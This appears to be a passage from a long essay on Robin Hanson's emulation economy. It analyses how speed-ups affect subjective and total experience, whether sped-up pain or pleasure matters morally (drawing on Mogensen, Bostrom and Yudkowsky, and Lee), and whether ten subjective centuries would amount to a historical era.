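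Slow retirement makes it cheap to survive until the end of the era, but the retiree experiences little time before then. It also exposes the retiree to more danger per subjective year, because wars and collapses happen in calendar time. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar month that something destroys the city's hardware. A worker at 1,000 times human speed faces that risk once every 83 subjective years, while a retiree at a thousandth of human speed faces it every 44 subjective minutes. Grace remarked of the slowest speeds that would save money that "immortality looks a lot like dying". At her middle estimate of the lowest useful speed, a mind would experience about three seconds of an emulation economy that lasted a thousand calendar years.

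Ordinarily, only biological humans and emulations that retire early would see both the beginning and the end of the era. Everyone else would know most of it from older colleagues or from records, much as people today know about the Middle Ages.

### Serial length and total experience

Total experience follows a different rule, because the same hardware can run either many slow minds or a few fast ones. Take hardware that can run ten billion minds at human speed:

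| How people use the hardware | Minds running at once | Serial length over two calendar years | Total experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human speed | 10 billion | 2 years | 20 billion years |
| 1,000 times human speed | 10 million | 2,000 years | 20 billion years |

A thousandfold speedup makes the era's history a thousand times longer in subjective time, but it doesn't increase the total number of subjective years lived by all the emulations, which depends on the amount of hardware. For comparison, eight billion biological humans would live 16 billion subjective years over the same two calendar years.

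Sandberg lists several benefits of speeding up a process, the most familiar being that more of it happens in a given time. Emulations on a fixed stock of hardware don't get this benefit, because each mind running a thousand times faster displaces a thousand slow ones. The remaining advantage is that a mind thinking for a thousand years can build on its own finished work, whereas a thousand people thinking side by side for a year each can't build on one another's.

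Speed also removes a practical difference between running lives in series and running them in parallel. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that lives run one after another normally take longer than the same lives run side by side, so a catastrophe is more likely to cut the series short. But a machine running at 1,000 times human speed can complete a thousand two-year lives in succession in two calendar years, the same time a thousand machines at human speed would take to run them in parallel. This doesn't settle whether the two arrangements are equally valuable, which is a moral question.

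The total number of subjective years is the same at any speed within the range where cost is proportional to speed, so a gradual slowdown within that range wouldn't change it. If growing cities forced emulations down from 1,000 to 100 times human speed, a mind running throughout the era would experience about 330 years, fewer than without the slowdown, but the same hardware would run ten times as many minds by the end. At speeds slow enough that memory costs as much as computing, a subjective year costs twice as much as it does for a fast mind, so a given budget buys half as many years.

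The total would be spread very unevenly among the people whose brains were copied. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. If 1,000 clans shared 20 billion subjective years equally, the copies in each clan would together live 20 million years. Children would be rare among emulations, and most workers would be near a peak productive age of 50 or more, so experienced adults would live most of those years.

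### Half of it happens in the last doubling

The examples so far keep the amount of hardware constant, but hardware would grow quickly during the era. If it doubles with the economy, starting at H human-speed minds, total experience over N doublings is

H × (T / ln 2) × (2^N − 1)

The last doubling contributes 2^(N−1) / (2^N − 1) of this, which is slightly more than half for any N above one. Suppose the era starts with enough hardware for a billion human-speed minds and lasts for ten monthly doublings:

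| Doubling | Subjective years added to the serial length | Subjective years of total experience | Share of total experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 83 | 120 million | 0.1% |
| 5th | 83 | 1.9 billion | 1.6% |
| 8th | 83 | 15 billion | 12.5% |
| 9th | 83 | 31 billion | 25% |
| 10th | 83 | 62 billion | 50% |
| All ten | 833 | 123 billion | 100% |

A typical worker's month is as long at the end of the era as at the beginning, but vastly more minds are living through it. The first five doublings take up half of the era's serial length but contain only 3% of its experience. The average moment of experience comes about 120 subjective years before the era ends, after more than 700 have passed.

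Experience could be concentrated even more heavily late in the era. In *Variations*, Hanson expects the emulation population, weighted by speed, to grow faster than the economy because computing keeps getting cheaper. If that population quadrupled each time the economy doubled, three quarters of all experience would fall in the last doubling. Hanson also expects the leading clans to increase their share of jobs over time, so copies of the few most successful people would have a larger share of the era's total experience than of its early population.

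So the era's end date affects total experience far more than serial length. If de novo AI took over one month early, the era would lose a tenth of its serial length and half of its total experience. If the era lasted for twenty doublings at the same rate, its serial length would double and its total experience would grow about a thousandfold, provided there was enough space and power for the hardware.

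Eras with the same serial length can also contain very different amounts of experience. If AI research takes ten months, the serial length is 833 years whether factories can double the hardware every month or only once a year. But with yearly doubling, hardware that could run a billion minds at human speed at the start would grow by less than 80% in the ten months, and total experience would be 1.1 billion years instead of the 123 billion that monthly doubling would give. The eight billion biological humans alive during the slower buildup would live through 6.7 billion years, about six times as much as all the emulations together.

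An era that lasted five hours and began with the same hardware would contain about 570,000 subjective years in total. A mind running at the typical speed would live through at most seven months of that.

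## Does a sped-up year matter morally as much as an ordinary one?

A kilo-em experiences a subjective year in less than nine hours. If a year of happiness or misery at that speed matters as much as an ordinary year of it, Hanson's era contains an enormous amount of both. If it matters only as much as nine ordinary hours, the era contains about a thousandth as much. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) calls people who hold the first view "subjectivists" and those who hold the second "objectivists".

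### The Principle of Subjective Rate of Time

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second of calendar time is about 17 minutes for the upload. It finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails in the time a dropped coffee mug takes to fall. They ask whether a court that sentences the upload to four years in prison should count calendar years or subjective years. Four calendar years would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four subjective years would be over in about 35 hours. They also ask whether, if a fast AI and a human are both in pain, it is more urgent to help the AI because it suffers for longer during every second of delay.

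Familiar ethical rules don't settle these cases, because biological humans all run at about the same speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time: wherever the duration of an experience matters in a basic way, "it is the experience's subjective duration that counts". They say they are only formulating the principle, not arguing for it.

They use "subjective duration" to mean something close to calendar time multiplied by speedup, not a person's impression of how fast time is going. A stimulant can make thoughts race, but it probably doesn't change the speed of the brain's basic computations much.

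Shulman and Bostrom use the idea to argue that digital minds could have far more welfare than people. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary", and list speed as one of nine ways to become one. If a mind lives through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they write, subjective time seems to be the correct measure of what it gains from a longer life. They cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who gave no argument for this, so the claim rests on intuition.

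Speeding up a mind gives more life to someone who already exists, while copying it adds welfare by creating new minds. Shulman and Bostrom point out that speed should therefore appeal to people who hold "person-affecting" views, on which we have reason to benefit existing people but not to create new ones.

### One life at several speeds

Many people find subjectivism obvious once they imagine running the same mind at different speeds. *Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen 2023) gives a careful version of this argument before rejecting it. In its thought experiment, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. Engineers later use the recordings to simulate her whole life, and we assume the simulation is conscious. They run it several times at different clock speeds, so that one run takes less than an hour and another decades.

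Every run goes through the same computations in the same order. At each point in her life, the simulated Simone has the same thoughts, feelings and memories, and she can't tell which run she is in. It seems to follow that her pleasures and pains make her life equally good in every run. But they last far longer in calendar time in some runs than in others, so calendar time can't be what matters.

Vacchablogga puts the underlying principle more briefly: if having one experience is exactly like having another, the two are equally good or bad.

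Choices about one's own future support the same conclusion. In *Subjective Duration*, Lee (2013) asks you to choose between two hours of equally intense pain, with your brain running at twice its normal speed during one of them. The common-sense choice is the hour at normal speed.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, borrows a case from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. You wake up in an arcade wearing a headset and learn that your whole life so far was a game that lasted a few minutes. If your brain really lived through those decades at high speed, and the machine didn't just give you false memories of them, it seems wrong to value them like a few minutes of any other game. But an objectivist who counts only pleasure and pain has to say that the sped-up life is worth no more than a few minutes of an ordinary game that was equally pleasant on average.

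### Judged duration and felt duration

Mogensen admits that the intuition is hard to give up. But he objects that we don't know what subjective duration is, and that on the best accounts of it, we have no reason to care about it in itself.

He first distinguishes judged duration from felt duration. Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that it has been at most five. Her mistake doesn't make the pain any less bad. So if subjective duration matters, it must be part of how the experience feels, not just a belief about its length. Psychologists have some evidence that felt and judged duration can differ. People with depression report that time passes slowly, but they estimate durations about as well as anyone else. Most research on time perception, however, doesn't try to separate the two.

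To a kilo-em who has always worked in a virtual office running at her own speed, time doesn't feel slow, because everything around her moves at the usual pace. So we can't argue that a sped-up year matters more because it feels slow. Mogensen instead asks whether the mental changes that make time feel slow to a person could be permanent features of other minds. He considers two theories of what those changes are.

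### The speed of thought

The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain how long an event feels by how fast a person thinks relative to what is happening around them. When a person's thoughts speed up but events don't, the events seem slow. Mogensen calls this theory cognitivism, and it fits reports from accidents. One driver whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said it seemed like five minutes before the car stopped, though it took only a few seconds.

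Cognitivism also fits an experiment in which volunteers dropped from a platform while watching a display that flickered slightly too fast for them to make out. Fear didn't help them see it any better, but they judged that their own falls lasted much longer than other people's. On the cognitivist account, their thoughts sped up while their vision stayed the same.

Suppose two toothaches are equally intense and each lasts ten minutes by the clock, but your thoughts race during one of them. If cognitivism is right, that toothache feels longer, but Mogensen sees no reason to call it worse merely because other thoughts were moving faster at the time. Racing thoughts might draw attention to the pain and make it more intense, but then the pain would be worse because it was more intense. He also thinks it is unclear whether faster thought tends to make pain more or less intense.

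A subjectivist might answer that speed of thought matters because it turns out to be what felt duration is, just as we care about nerve cells firing only when we know that the firing is pain. Mogensen thinks this comparison fails. We know how bad pain is from having it, whatever it consists of. We understand felt duration much less well, so whether we should care about it depends on what it turns out to be.

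*The Subject in Subjective Time* gives a better reply. Speeding up a few thoughts feels like a racing mind, but speeding up the part of the mind that perceives would make the whole world seem to move in slow motion. We can infer little about that second case from our indifference to racing thoughts.

The reply applies even more strongly to emulations, because a faster computer speeds up everything in the brain, including the processes that produce the pain. In Mogensen's toothache example, the pain stays fixed and only the accompanying thoughts change. The example is a fair test of cognitivism, but it doesn't show how to value a pain when the whole mind runs faster.

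Cognitivism also gives odd results for emulations. A kilo-em watching a real mug fall would have a very long experience, because she thinks so fast relative to the fall. If she watched a virtual mug fall in an office that runs at her own speed, the ratio of her thinking speed to the mug's speed would be the same as for a human in an ordinary office. Her felt duration would then depend on what she was watching, even if her brain ran at the same speed in both cases.

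### The number of frames

The other theory treats experience as a series of separate frames, like a film. The biologist Karl Ernst von Baer suggested this in 1864, and the philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme has recently defended a version of it. Each frame feels like one unit of time, so the more frames an event fills, the longer it feels.

Some evidence supports the idea of frames. People sometimes see a spinning disk turn backwards under steady light, as it can on film because a camera takes separate pictures. In one experiment, two opposite shifts in a stream of vertical lines cancelled each other out if they came within 290 to 450 milliseconds of each other. When researchers showed shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled, although the last two were closer together. It looks as if the brain had started a new frame before the third shift.

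A subjectivist could say that the same minute of pain would be worse if it contained more frames because frames are the units that make up pain. Mogensen answers that a mind with continuous experience seems possible. Its minute of pain would contain no separate frames, infinitely many, or just one, and none of those numbers gives a sensible comparison with our pain.

He then looks for another reason why more frames would be worse. One possibility is that short frames preserve peaks of pain that long frames average out. Suppose badness rises with the square of intensity, and a pain alternates between intensities of 2 and 8. In one long frame, the average intensity is 5, so the badness is 25. If each intensity gets its own short frame, the average badness is (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. Shorter frames could therefore make some pains worse, but not a pain of constant intensity.

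The other possibility is that we aren't conscious all the time. Suppose each conscious moment lasts x milliseconds, with a gap of y milliseconds before the next. Pain then fills only x / (x + y) of the time that we think it fills. If more conscious moments fit into the same period, each as long as before, there is more pain. The most that could happen is that the gaps disappear, which multiplies the pain by

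(x + y) / x = 1 + y/x

| Share of ordinary waking life in which we are conscious | Greatest possible increase in pain |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

For a kilo-em's pain to be a thousand times worse per calendar hour than ours, humans would have to be unconscious for 99.9% of their waking lives. Nobody knows what x and y are, or whether there are any gaps, but gaps that large seem very unlikely.

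For emulations, the increase would probably be zero. The formula assumes that conscious moments keep their length while the gaps between them shrink, but a faster computer shortens both by the same factor, so pain fills the same share of each hour. Mogensen also notes that this explanation doesn't really support subjectivism, because the pain gets worse by filling more clock time.

The thesis mentions a way to avoid the cap, which it credits to Michael St. Jules. If conscious moments have no length, any number of them can fit into an hour, and we can count them instead of adding up their lengths. The thesis describes this as unlikely.

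### Are the fast and slow runs equally good?

The simulation argument doesn't depend on either theory, so Mogensen answers it separately. He starts with its claim that Simone's experiences are indistinguishable in every run. To say that two experiences are indistinguishable, we have to match up their moments. If we match them by the clock, a slow Simone is still an infant when a fast one is old, so their experiences are easy to tell apart. If we match them by subjective time, they are indistinguishable, but then we have assumed that subjective time is the right measure.

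It might be enough that some way of matching them exists, whatever it is. Mogensen rejects this with an example. Imagine a mind that feels a constant pain and remembers only the last few milliseconds. In one case it exists for one second, and in the other for two. Match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one:

f(t) = 2t

Each moment of one pain is now paired with exactly one moment of the other, and the two moments in each pair feel the same. By this test the two pains are indistinguishable, but the second is surely worse, because it feels the same as the first at every moment and lasts twice as long.

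The example shows that pains can match moment for moment without being equally bad, but it isn't much like Simone's case. A mind running as a program at a fixed speed goes through twice as many steps in two seconds of pain as in one, while all of Simone's runs have the same number of steps. A subjectivist can therefore agree that the two-second pain is worse, and explain this by the amount of processing instead of the clock time.

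Mogensen considers an argument based on processing. The Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, describes a computation as a sequence of states, without including how long each state lasts. If the mind is a computation of this kind, two runs with the same states should be equally good, however long they take. Mogensen replies that this argument "fetishizes a well-known limitation" of such models. Real experience happens in time, so a theory of the mind that leaves time out is incomplete. People who think the mind is a computation generally accept this and add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation.

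This reply removes one reason to think the runs are equally good, without giving any reason to think they differ. A complete theory of digestion would also have to include time, but that wouldn't mean that digesting a meal slowly gives you more food.

### What Mogensen leaves open

Mogensen thinks it is more plausible than it first appears that calendar time is what matters, but he offers no positive argument for this view and doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. He denies that longer felt duration makes an experience better or worse in itself, if its intensity and clock time stay the same. He doesn't deny that felt duration exists or that a simulated mind could feel pain. A fast mind's pain could still be worse for another reason, such as being more intense.

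He also gives some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally. A longer pain may usually be worse because it contains more of something else, and runs of the same computations might contain equal amounts of it.

An emulation's subjective time is a measure of its mental activity. If a longer pain is worse because it involves more mental activity, then a sped-up year counts as much as an ordinary one, whatever felt duration is and whether or not it matters.

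In *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his paper, Mogensen says that we should put significantly less weight on the welfare of fast digital minds than we might have done. He gives no figure for digital minds. For animals, he thinks there is a 10–30% chance that there are morally relevant differences in the rate of subjective experience. Jason Schukraft, an animal welfare researcher, reported 70% in 2020.

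### Steps and the gaps between them

A commenter on the summary argues that experience is a series of discrete states, and that the number of states in an experience determines how long it lasts. On this view, playing the same states faster makes no more sense than speeding up the whole numbers. Mogensen replies that the basic units of time in physics, if there are any, needn't match the steps of a computation, since the same computation could be spread over more or fewer of those units.

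Counting a computer's steps wouldn't work well in any case. A simulation with microsecond steps takes a thousand times as many steps as one with millisecond steps to model the same second of the same brain, but we wouldn't expect it to suffer a thousand times as much. We would have to count events in the mind, such as thoughts or sensations, and it is hard to say where one thought ends and the next begins. We can avoid this problem for an emulation by comparing it with the brain it copies, but an AI built from scratch has no original to compare it with.

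Another commenter points out that when a processor's clock speed is lowered, signals cross the chip as fast as before, but the pause before the next signals is longer. The commenter thinks this pause matters no more than a period of unconsciousness. If so, a slow run of Simone's life contains the same experience as a fast one, with more empty time in between, and even an objectivist could call the two runs equally good.

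Suppose the engineers freeze the program for a year in the middle of Simone's headache and then restart it. It would be strange to say that she had a headache for a year. The same reasoning applies to a slow clock, which amounts to a very large number of very short freezes.

However, Hanson's emulations would mostly get their speed from extra processors, not faster clocks. A chip that updates a slow emulation's neurons in turn works continuously, so some part of the brain is always being updated. An objectivist could say that the emulation's pain continues throughout.

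An objectivist who says this has to accept that running minds slowly is a cheap way to produce happiness. A contented retiree running at a thousandth of human speed needs very little computing and has less than nine hours of thought in a calendar year, but an objectivist counts that as a full year of contentment. On this view, anyone who wanted the most happiness for their money would run everybody as slowly as possible, at least until memory became the main cost.

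*The Subject in Subjective Time* suggests why this looks wrong. Suppose you slow a brain down and photograph it at fixed intervals. Each molecule of a hormone will appear in more of the photographs, but the brain hasn't processed any more of the hormone. The thesis thinks that objectivists make a similar mistake when they take snapshots of how someone feels and add them up. They calculate

∫ E(t) dt

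where E(t) is how good or bad the experience is at calendar time t. The thesis proposes

∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

where T′(t) is how fast the mind itself is moving through its mental life. For a constant speedup of 1,000, T′ is 1,000, and the total is a thousand times larger.

The reasoning behind this formula is that pain is bad for someone, so we should ask how much of that person's mental life it fills. According to the thesis, Mogensen replied that it isn't obvious we should identify a person with her thoughts rather than her feelings. If she is her feelings, the speed of her thoughts gives us no independent way to measure how much pain she has.

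### Lee's retrospective view

Lee shares the intuition that the hour with the faster brain is worse, but he doesn't think a long experience has a total felt duration. He thinks consciousness is a series of very short experiences, each presenting a brief stretch of events. One of these short experiences can present a sound as long or short, but a five-minute headache is, in his view, a series of them, and has no felt length beyond how long it seems when you look back on it.

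Lee imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second event seems as long to Slowly as a two-second event does to Quickly. If both have five minutes of equally intense pain, it may seem longer to Slowly afterwards, but the pain is the same at every moment. Lee reluctantly concludes that there may be no relevant difference between the two pains themselves.

This doesn't help the objectivist either, because by the same reasoning five minutes of constant pain is no different in itself from fifteen. The moments match one to one, as in Mogensen's example, and Lee doesn't think clock time is part of what an experience is like. The only remaining difference is the impression each pain leaves afterwards, which seems a poor guide to how bad the pain was. That impression can change over time, some people have no clear impression at all, and erasing a patient's memory of painful surgery wouldn't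 make the surgery painless.

Lee accepts these consequences and recognizes that they pose a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up pleasure and pain, as nearly every moral theory sometimes requires. Mogensen avoids the problem by building the felt duration of a long experience from the felt durations of its parts. If Lee is right, it is hard to say how much experience Hanson's era contains, but it is just as hard to say how much an ordinary human life contains.

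### An hour of pain at 1,000 times human speed

"An hour of pain" could mean two things for a kilo-em. If she is in pain for a calendar hour, she has 1,000 subjective hours of it. If she has a subjective hour of pain, it is over in 3.6 seconds. The table compares each with the same pain in a biological human:

| The kilo-em's pain | Subjectivist | Objectivist | Half credence in each | 10% subjectivist, 90% objectivist |
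| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One calendar hour | 1,000 human hours | 1 human hour | about 500 human hours | about 100 human hours |
| One subjective hour | 1 human hour | 3.6 human seconds | about 30 human minutes | about 6 human minutes |

The last two columns average the views' answers, weighted by their probabilities. The subjectivist's number is so much larger that even a 1% credence in subjectivism makes a kilo-em's calendar hour count for about 11 human hours.

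But these averages assume that both views give the human's hour the same value. Suppose a kilo-em instead starts from her own pain and values a calendar hour of it at 1,000 on both views. A human's hour of pain is then worth 1 to a subjectivist and 1,000 to an objectivist. If she gives each view half her credence, the human's hour averages about 500, so her own counts for only about twice as much.

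So the same uncertainty gives a ratio of 500 to 1 or 2 to 1, depending on whose pain we start from. People naturally start from human pain because it is the kind they know, but an emulation could give the same reason for starting from hers. Having some credence in both views therefore doesn't give us a single ratio.

Some decisions don't require settling whether subjective time or clock time matters morally. Suppose a doctor can spare either a human or a kilo-em, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human, one clock hour of equally intense pain. Neither view counts the kilo-em's pain for less, so a doctor with any credence in subjectivism should help the kilo-em first, unless something else favours the human. The choice is less clear when running minds faster uses hardware that could have run more minds. Ten million kilo-ems live 20 billion subjective years in two calendar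 years, but objectivists would count only 20 million.

### Projects, relationships and achievements

Most people want more from life than pleasure and the absence of pain, and many of the other things they want don't seem to depend on clock time. A kilo-em who spends thirty subjective years on a mathematical proof finishes it in 11 calendar days, but the proof is as difficult and takes her as much thought as it would at ordinary speed. Shulman and Bostrom mention a theory on which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans with many layers of smaller plans, and neither the difficulty of a goal nor the structure of a plan depends on clock time.

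They analyse friendship in a similar way, suggesting that it may consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction. Two kilo-ems can build up forty years of that history in 15 days, so it would be odd to say that they had been friends for only two weeks.

Friendship is harder between minds that run at different speeds. A kilo-em who stayed at full speed would wait 18,000 subjective years for a newborn biological child to turn eighteen. She could slow down to human speed for visits, but her colleagues would live through 42 days during each hour she spent with the child. Projects in the physical world would also seem slow to her. If she planted an oak, the era would end before it was much more than a seedling.

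Theories that base welfare on getting what you want can lead back to the original dispute. Mogensen cites the philosopher Dale Dorsey, who thinks desires matter more when people hold them for longer, because they affect more moments of a life. Chris Heathwood thinks what counts is how long you want something while you have it. Both views leave open whether to measure that duration in calendar time or subjective time. In calendar time, a kilo-em who has what she wants throughout a career of one subjective century has it for only 37 days.

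Being an objectivist about pleasure and pain while counting achievements and friendships in full would give a lopsided picture of a fast life. If a kilo-em were miserable throughout her career but made one great discovery, we would have to weigh a lifetime's achievement against only five weeks of suffering. Overwork would seem to do little harm, even in an economy where emulations spend most of their time working.

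The combined view better handles the case of the prisoner who serves four calendar years at 1,000 times human speed. Even if her unhappiness counts for only four years, the sentence takes away 4,000 subjective years in which she could have worked, learned and made friends. An objectivist can therefore call the sentence monstrous without measuring her suffering in subjective time.

Spurs would get much less from these other goods. A spur that works for two hours and then ends has no time to make a friend or finish a project of its own. If its work counts as part of its original's life, the achievement may benefit the original, even though the spur had the experience. If the spur counts as a separate person, nearly all of its welfare comes from how those two hours felt, and the objectivist counts them as about seven seconds.

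## Would centuries of fast time amount to centuries of history?

A historian might call an era important because many generations lived through it, because a lot changed, because it contained many lives, or because it shaped what came afterwards. Past eras differ enormously in calendar length, but Hanson points out in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* that they contained similar amounts of economic growth and roughly similar numbers of people. A ten-month emulation era, with minds running at 1,000 times human speed, would compare with them like this:

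| | Foraging | Farming | Industry so far | Emulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar length | 2 million years | 10,000 years | 275 years | 10 months |
| Generations | 80,000 | 390 | 11 | 8 |
| Doublings of the economy | 9 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Lives | 50–100 billion | 50–100 billion | 20 billion | 12 billion or more |

The human generations in the table last 25 years. For emulations, which rarely raise children, it counts century-long careers instead.

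The number of lives depends on how many emulations there are, and Hanson expects many billions, perhaps trillions. With monthly doubling, the era contains about 120 subjective years of experience for each emulation running at the end. If ten billion are running by then, that makes 1.2 trillion subjective years, enough for 12 billion century-long careers. But if every spur counts as a separate life, and the average mind lasts 4.4 hours as in the earlier example, the same experience makes 2.4 quadrillion lives. Neither figure is a good measure of history, because a spur that checks invoices for two hours adds as much to a count of lives as the founder of a religion.

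### Growth as the emulations would live it

To a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, an economy that doubles every month doubles once in 83 years, so it grows by about 0.8% per subjective year. By Hanson's figures, the industrial economy grows by 4.7% a year and the farming economy grew by 0.07%. Emulations would experience growth about a sixth as fast as ours and 12 times as fast as a farmer's. Hanson concludes that their world would seem more stable to them than ours does to us. An emulation that works for a century would see the economy grow 2.3-fold, compared with more than sixfold for someone who works for 40 years today.

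In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson (2012) observes that people's values have changed faster when humanity's power and capacity grew faster. If cultural change follows growth, a subjective century in a slow-growing economy should bring less of it than a century does now. This complicates the claim that ten subjective centuries leave room for a whole age of cultural and social change.

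The era would still contain ten doublings, which multiply the economy by 1,024, as much growth as any earlier era had. On this reasoning, though, the growth makes it a full era, and the centuries matter only because they give people time to respond. If every emulation ran at human speed, the economy would still grow a thousandfold in ten months, but nobody would have time to write new laws or raise a child under them. Hanson's scenario has both the growth and the time, so his claim is plausible on either measure, provided the economy doubles every month.

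If factories allow the economy to double only once a year, a kilo-em lives through a thousand years per doubling, the same pace as in the farming era. If the em era still ended after ten months, it would be as long as Hanson's in years lived, but the economy would not have doubled even once, so it would hardly count as an era in terms of growth.

The kind of growth may matter too. If half of it comes from adding minds and half from innovation, technology improves by about 0.4% per subjective year. Farming economies also grew mainly by adding people who lived near subsistence. Farming societies still greatly expanded war, trade, law, class and religion, but they had about 10,000 years to do it.

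Most of the strangeness in Hanson's book comes from how emulations differ from us, and that change happens as the era begins. The changes his chapter summaries list within the era are a growing economy and population, cheaper computing, and typical speeds that rise and then fall. Hanson therefore makes a better case for an enormous transition than for ten eventful centuries after it.

### What can change while the physical world stands still

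Speeding up a mind slows down everything outside it. For a kilo-em, familiar events would take this long:

| Event | Calendar time | Subjective time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A message to the far side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | about 1 minute |
| A drive across a city | 30 minutes | 3 weeks |
| A flight | 5 hours | 7 months |
| One season | 3 months | 250 years |
| A flight to Mars | 7 months | 580 years |
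| A human pregnancy | 9 months | 750 years |

Emulations could live for centuries without seeing the seasons change. They would avoid most physical travel by sending copies of their minds as data, but they couldn't send factories or raw materials that way. Hanson thinks travel to other planets would be so slow that the whole era would take place on Earth.

Law, religion, philosophy, mathematics, literature and politics need little besides minds, records and conversation, so they could go through several centuries of development. Emulations can design software at full speed but have to run it on computers that seem a thousand times slower to them. Hanson imagines a very fast programmer, or a small team, spending a whole subjective lifetime on a single system.

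Social science might advance especially far. Holden Karnofsky of the blog Cold Takes argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* that the field progresses slowly because researchers can rarely run well-controlled experiments on people. With emulations, they could have one copy of a person meditate for two years and compare it with a copy that didn't. At 1,000 times human speed, the experiment would take less than 18 hours of calendar time. He also suggests that people could have copies study a philosophical question for years and report back. A society that learned this much about itself might change its institutions more often than ours does, or it might settle on ones it wanted to keep.

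Medicine, chemistry and much of engineering would lag behind. A two-year trial on living tissue would take 2,000 subjective years, so it couldn't finish before the era ended. Simulations could replace some experiments, but only where researchers already understood the physics or biology well enough to trust the results. Emulations might therefore develop legal theory for eight centuries but get less than a year's worth of results from slow experiments.

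Construction would be slow only from the emulations' point of view. A commenter on Hanson's *Caplan on Age of Em* estimates that an economy doubling every month could surround the sun with thin solar cells in about two years. To a kilo-em, each doubling would seem to take a long lifetime.

Emulated leaders would have more subjective time to respond to a missile launch, because speeding up minds doesn't speed up missiles. Sandberg notes that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, and five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi, which leaves human leaders almost no time to talk. Kilo-em leaders would have three weeks in the first case and three and a half days in the second. Their crises might be easier to settle than ours once a weapon was in the air, but they would also have centuries of subjective time in every calendar year in which to start new ones.

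### Cultural change among copies

Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred to a thousand people, roughly as many as lived in a farming village, which the *Introduction* says usually had 500 to 2,000. He also expects the leading clans to know each other very well. Copies diverge over time, but they start with far less variety than even a small country has.

Most emulations would also be past subjective middle age, and Hanson expects older minds to prefer peace to excitement. In human societies, attitudes change partly because the young replace the old, but an employer of emulations could keep copying a worker archived early in the era. A mind trained in the first calendar month could be at work in the ninth, more than six subjective centuries later, with its opinions unchanged. If a worker became depressed or lovesick, her team might go back to an earlier version of her.

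Short-lived copies would also slow change. In the earlier example of a worker who makes ten spurs a day, spurs have 20 of the 44 hours of experience, and nobody remembers those hours afterwards. The spurs' work survives, but whatever else they learned or came to doubt while doing it is mostly lost. Hanson acknowledges that using spurs means giving up chances to learn from the task.

Caplan thinks selection would narrow the population even further. In his first criticism of the book, at Econlib (2016), he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people have worked very long hours before and remained recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week. France and Germany both had revolutions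 in 1848, so long hours don't prevent political upheaval. Submissiveness might prevent it, and an employer choosing whom to copy could select for submissive workers much more strictly than a nineteenth-century factory owner could.

Nobody knows how much these features would slow cultural change, but Hanson's claim depends on it. If emulations' culture changed a tenth as fast per subjective year as ours, 833 subjective years would bring roughly as much change as our last 83 years, which included the end of most colonial empires, the contraceptive pill and the internet. Hanson's claim would still hold at that rate. If their culture changed a hundredth as fast, the whole era would bring only about eight years' worth of change, and the claim would fail.

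### Cultures divided by speed

Differences in speed would work against this uniformity. Hanson expects emulations to gather at standard speeds, each with its own culture. Over ten calendar months, a group at 125 times human speed would live through 104 years, one at 1,000 times through 833, and one at 8,000 times through 6,667. If an emulation from the slowest group visited the fastest once a year, by her own reckoning, 64 years would pass there between visits.

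In the *Introduction*, Hanson uses music to explain how distance breaks up a culture. If fashions change every ten years and a signal takes a billion years to arrive, distant places can't follow the same fashion. Distance would divide kilo-ems on Earth less. Those on opposite sides of the planet would wait a minute or two for each other's messages, which is too long for ordinary conversation, but they could easily keep up with each other's music, news and politics.

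Differences in speed would divide even people who live on the same street, because the slower group couldn't keep up with what the faster one produces. Speed is also a mark of status, so it would divide them by class too. Hanson thinks cultures running at other speeds would attract visitors looking for somewhere exotic.

Work teams would also add variety. Hanson expects newly copied teams to develop their own cultures quickly, since their members mostly socialise with each other. But members of a team often end or retire together, and their customs may disappear when they do. Cultures shared across a city, or among emulations running at the same speed, would probably last longer because new workers keep arriving to learn them. The era might therefore have many local histories, though most would involve copies of the same thousand people.

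### What the era would leave behind

Hanson thinks that understanding the emulation economy should help us understand whatever grows out of it, but he claims little else about what comes next. In the interview with MIT IDE, he says that something else may happen after a year or two, but "I know not what". An era can strongly influence the next one without making it predictable. Medieval farmers helped make industry possible, but an expert on farming in 1300 couldn't have predicted railways.

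Emulations could still have a large influence on what follows. If they build the de novo AI that replaces them, they decide who owns it and what it is for. In earlier transitions, those who adopted the new way of life quickly displaced or dominated those who didn't. Hanson notes that the gains have been shared more widely each time, from the first humans to the first farmers to the first industrial cities, because others became better at copying the leaders. He expects emulations to break this trend, since copies of a tiny fraction of humanity would dominate the new society.

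Karnofsky argues that a society of "digital people", his term for minds like emulations, could make its institutions permanent. Human regimes end partly because rulers die and circumstances change. A digital ruler needn't age, and whoever controls a virtual world could program it to block any change of government, or to reset to an earlier point whenever such a change was about to happen. Karnofsky thinks people could use the same methods to protect basic rights forever, so the outcome might be very good or very bad depending on how the society was set up.

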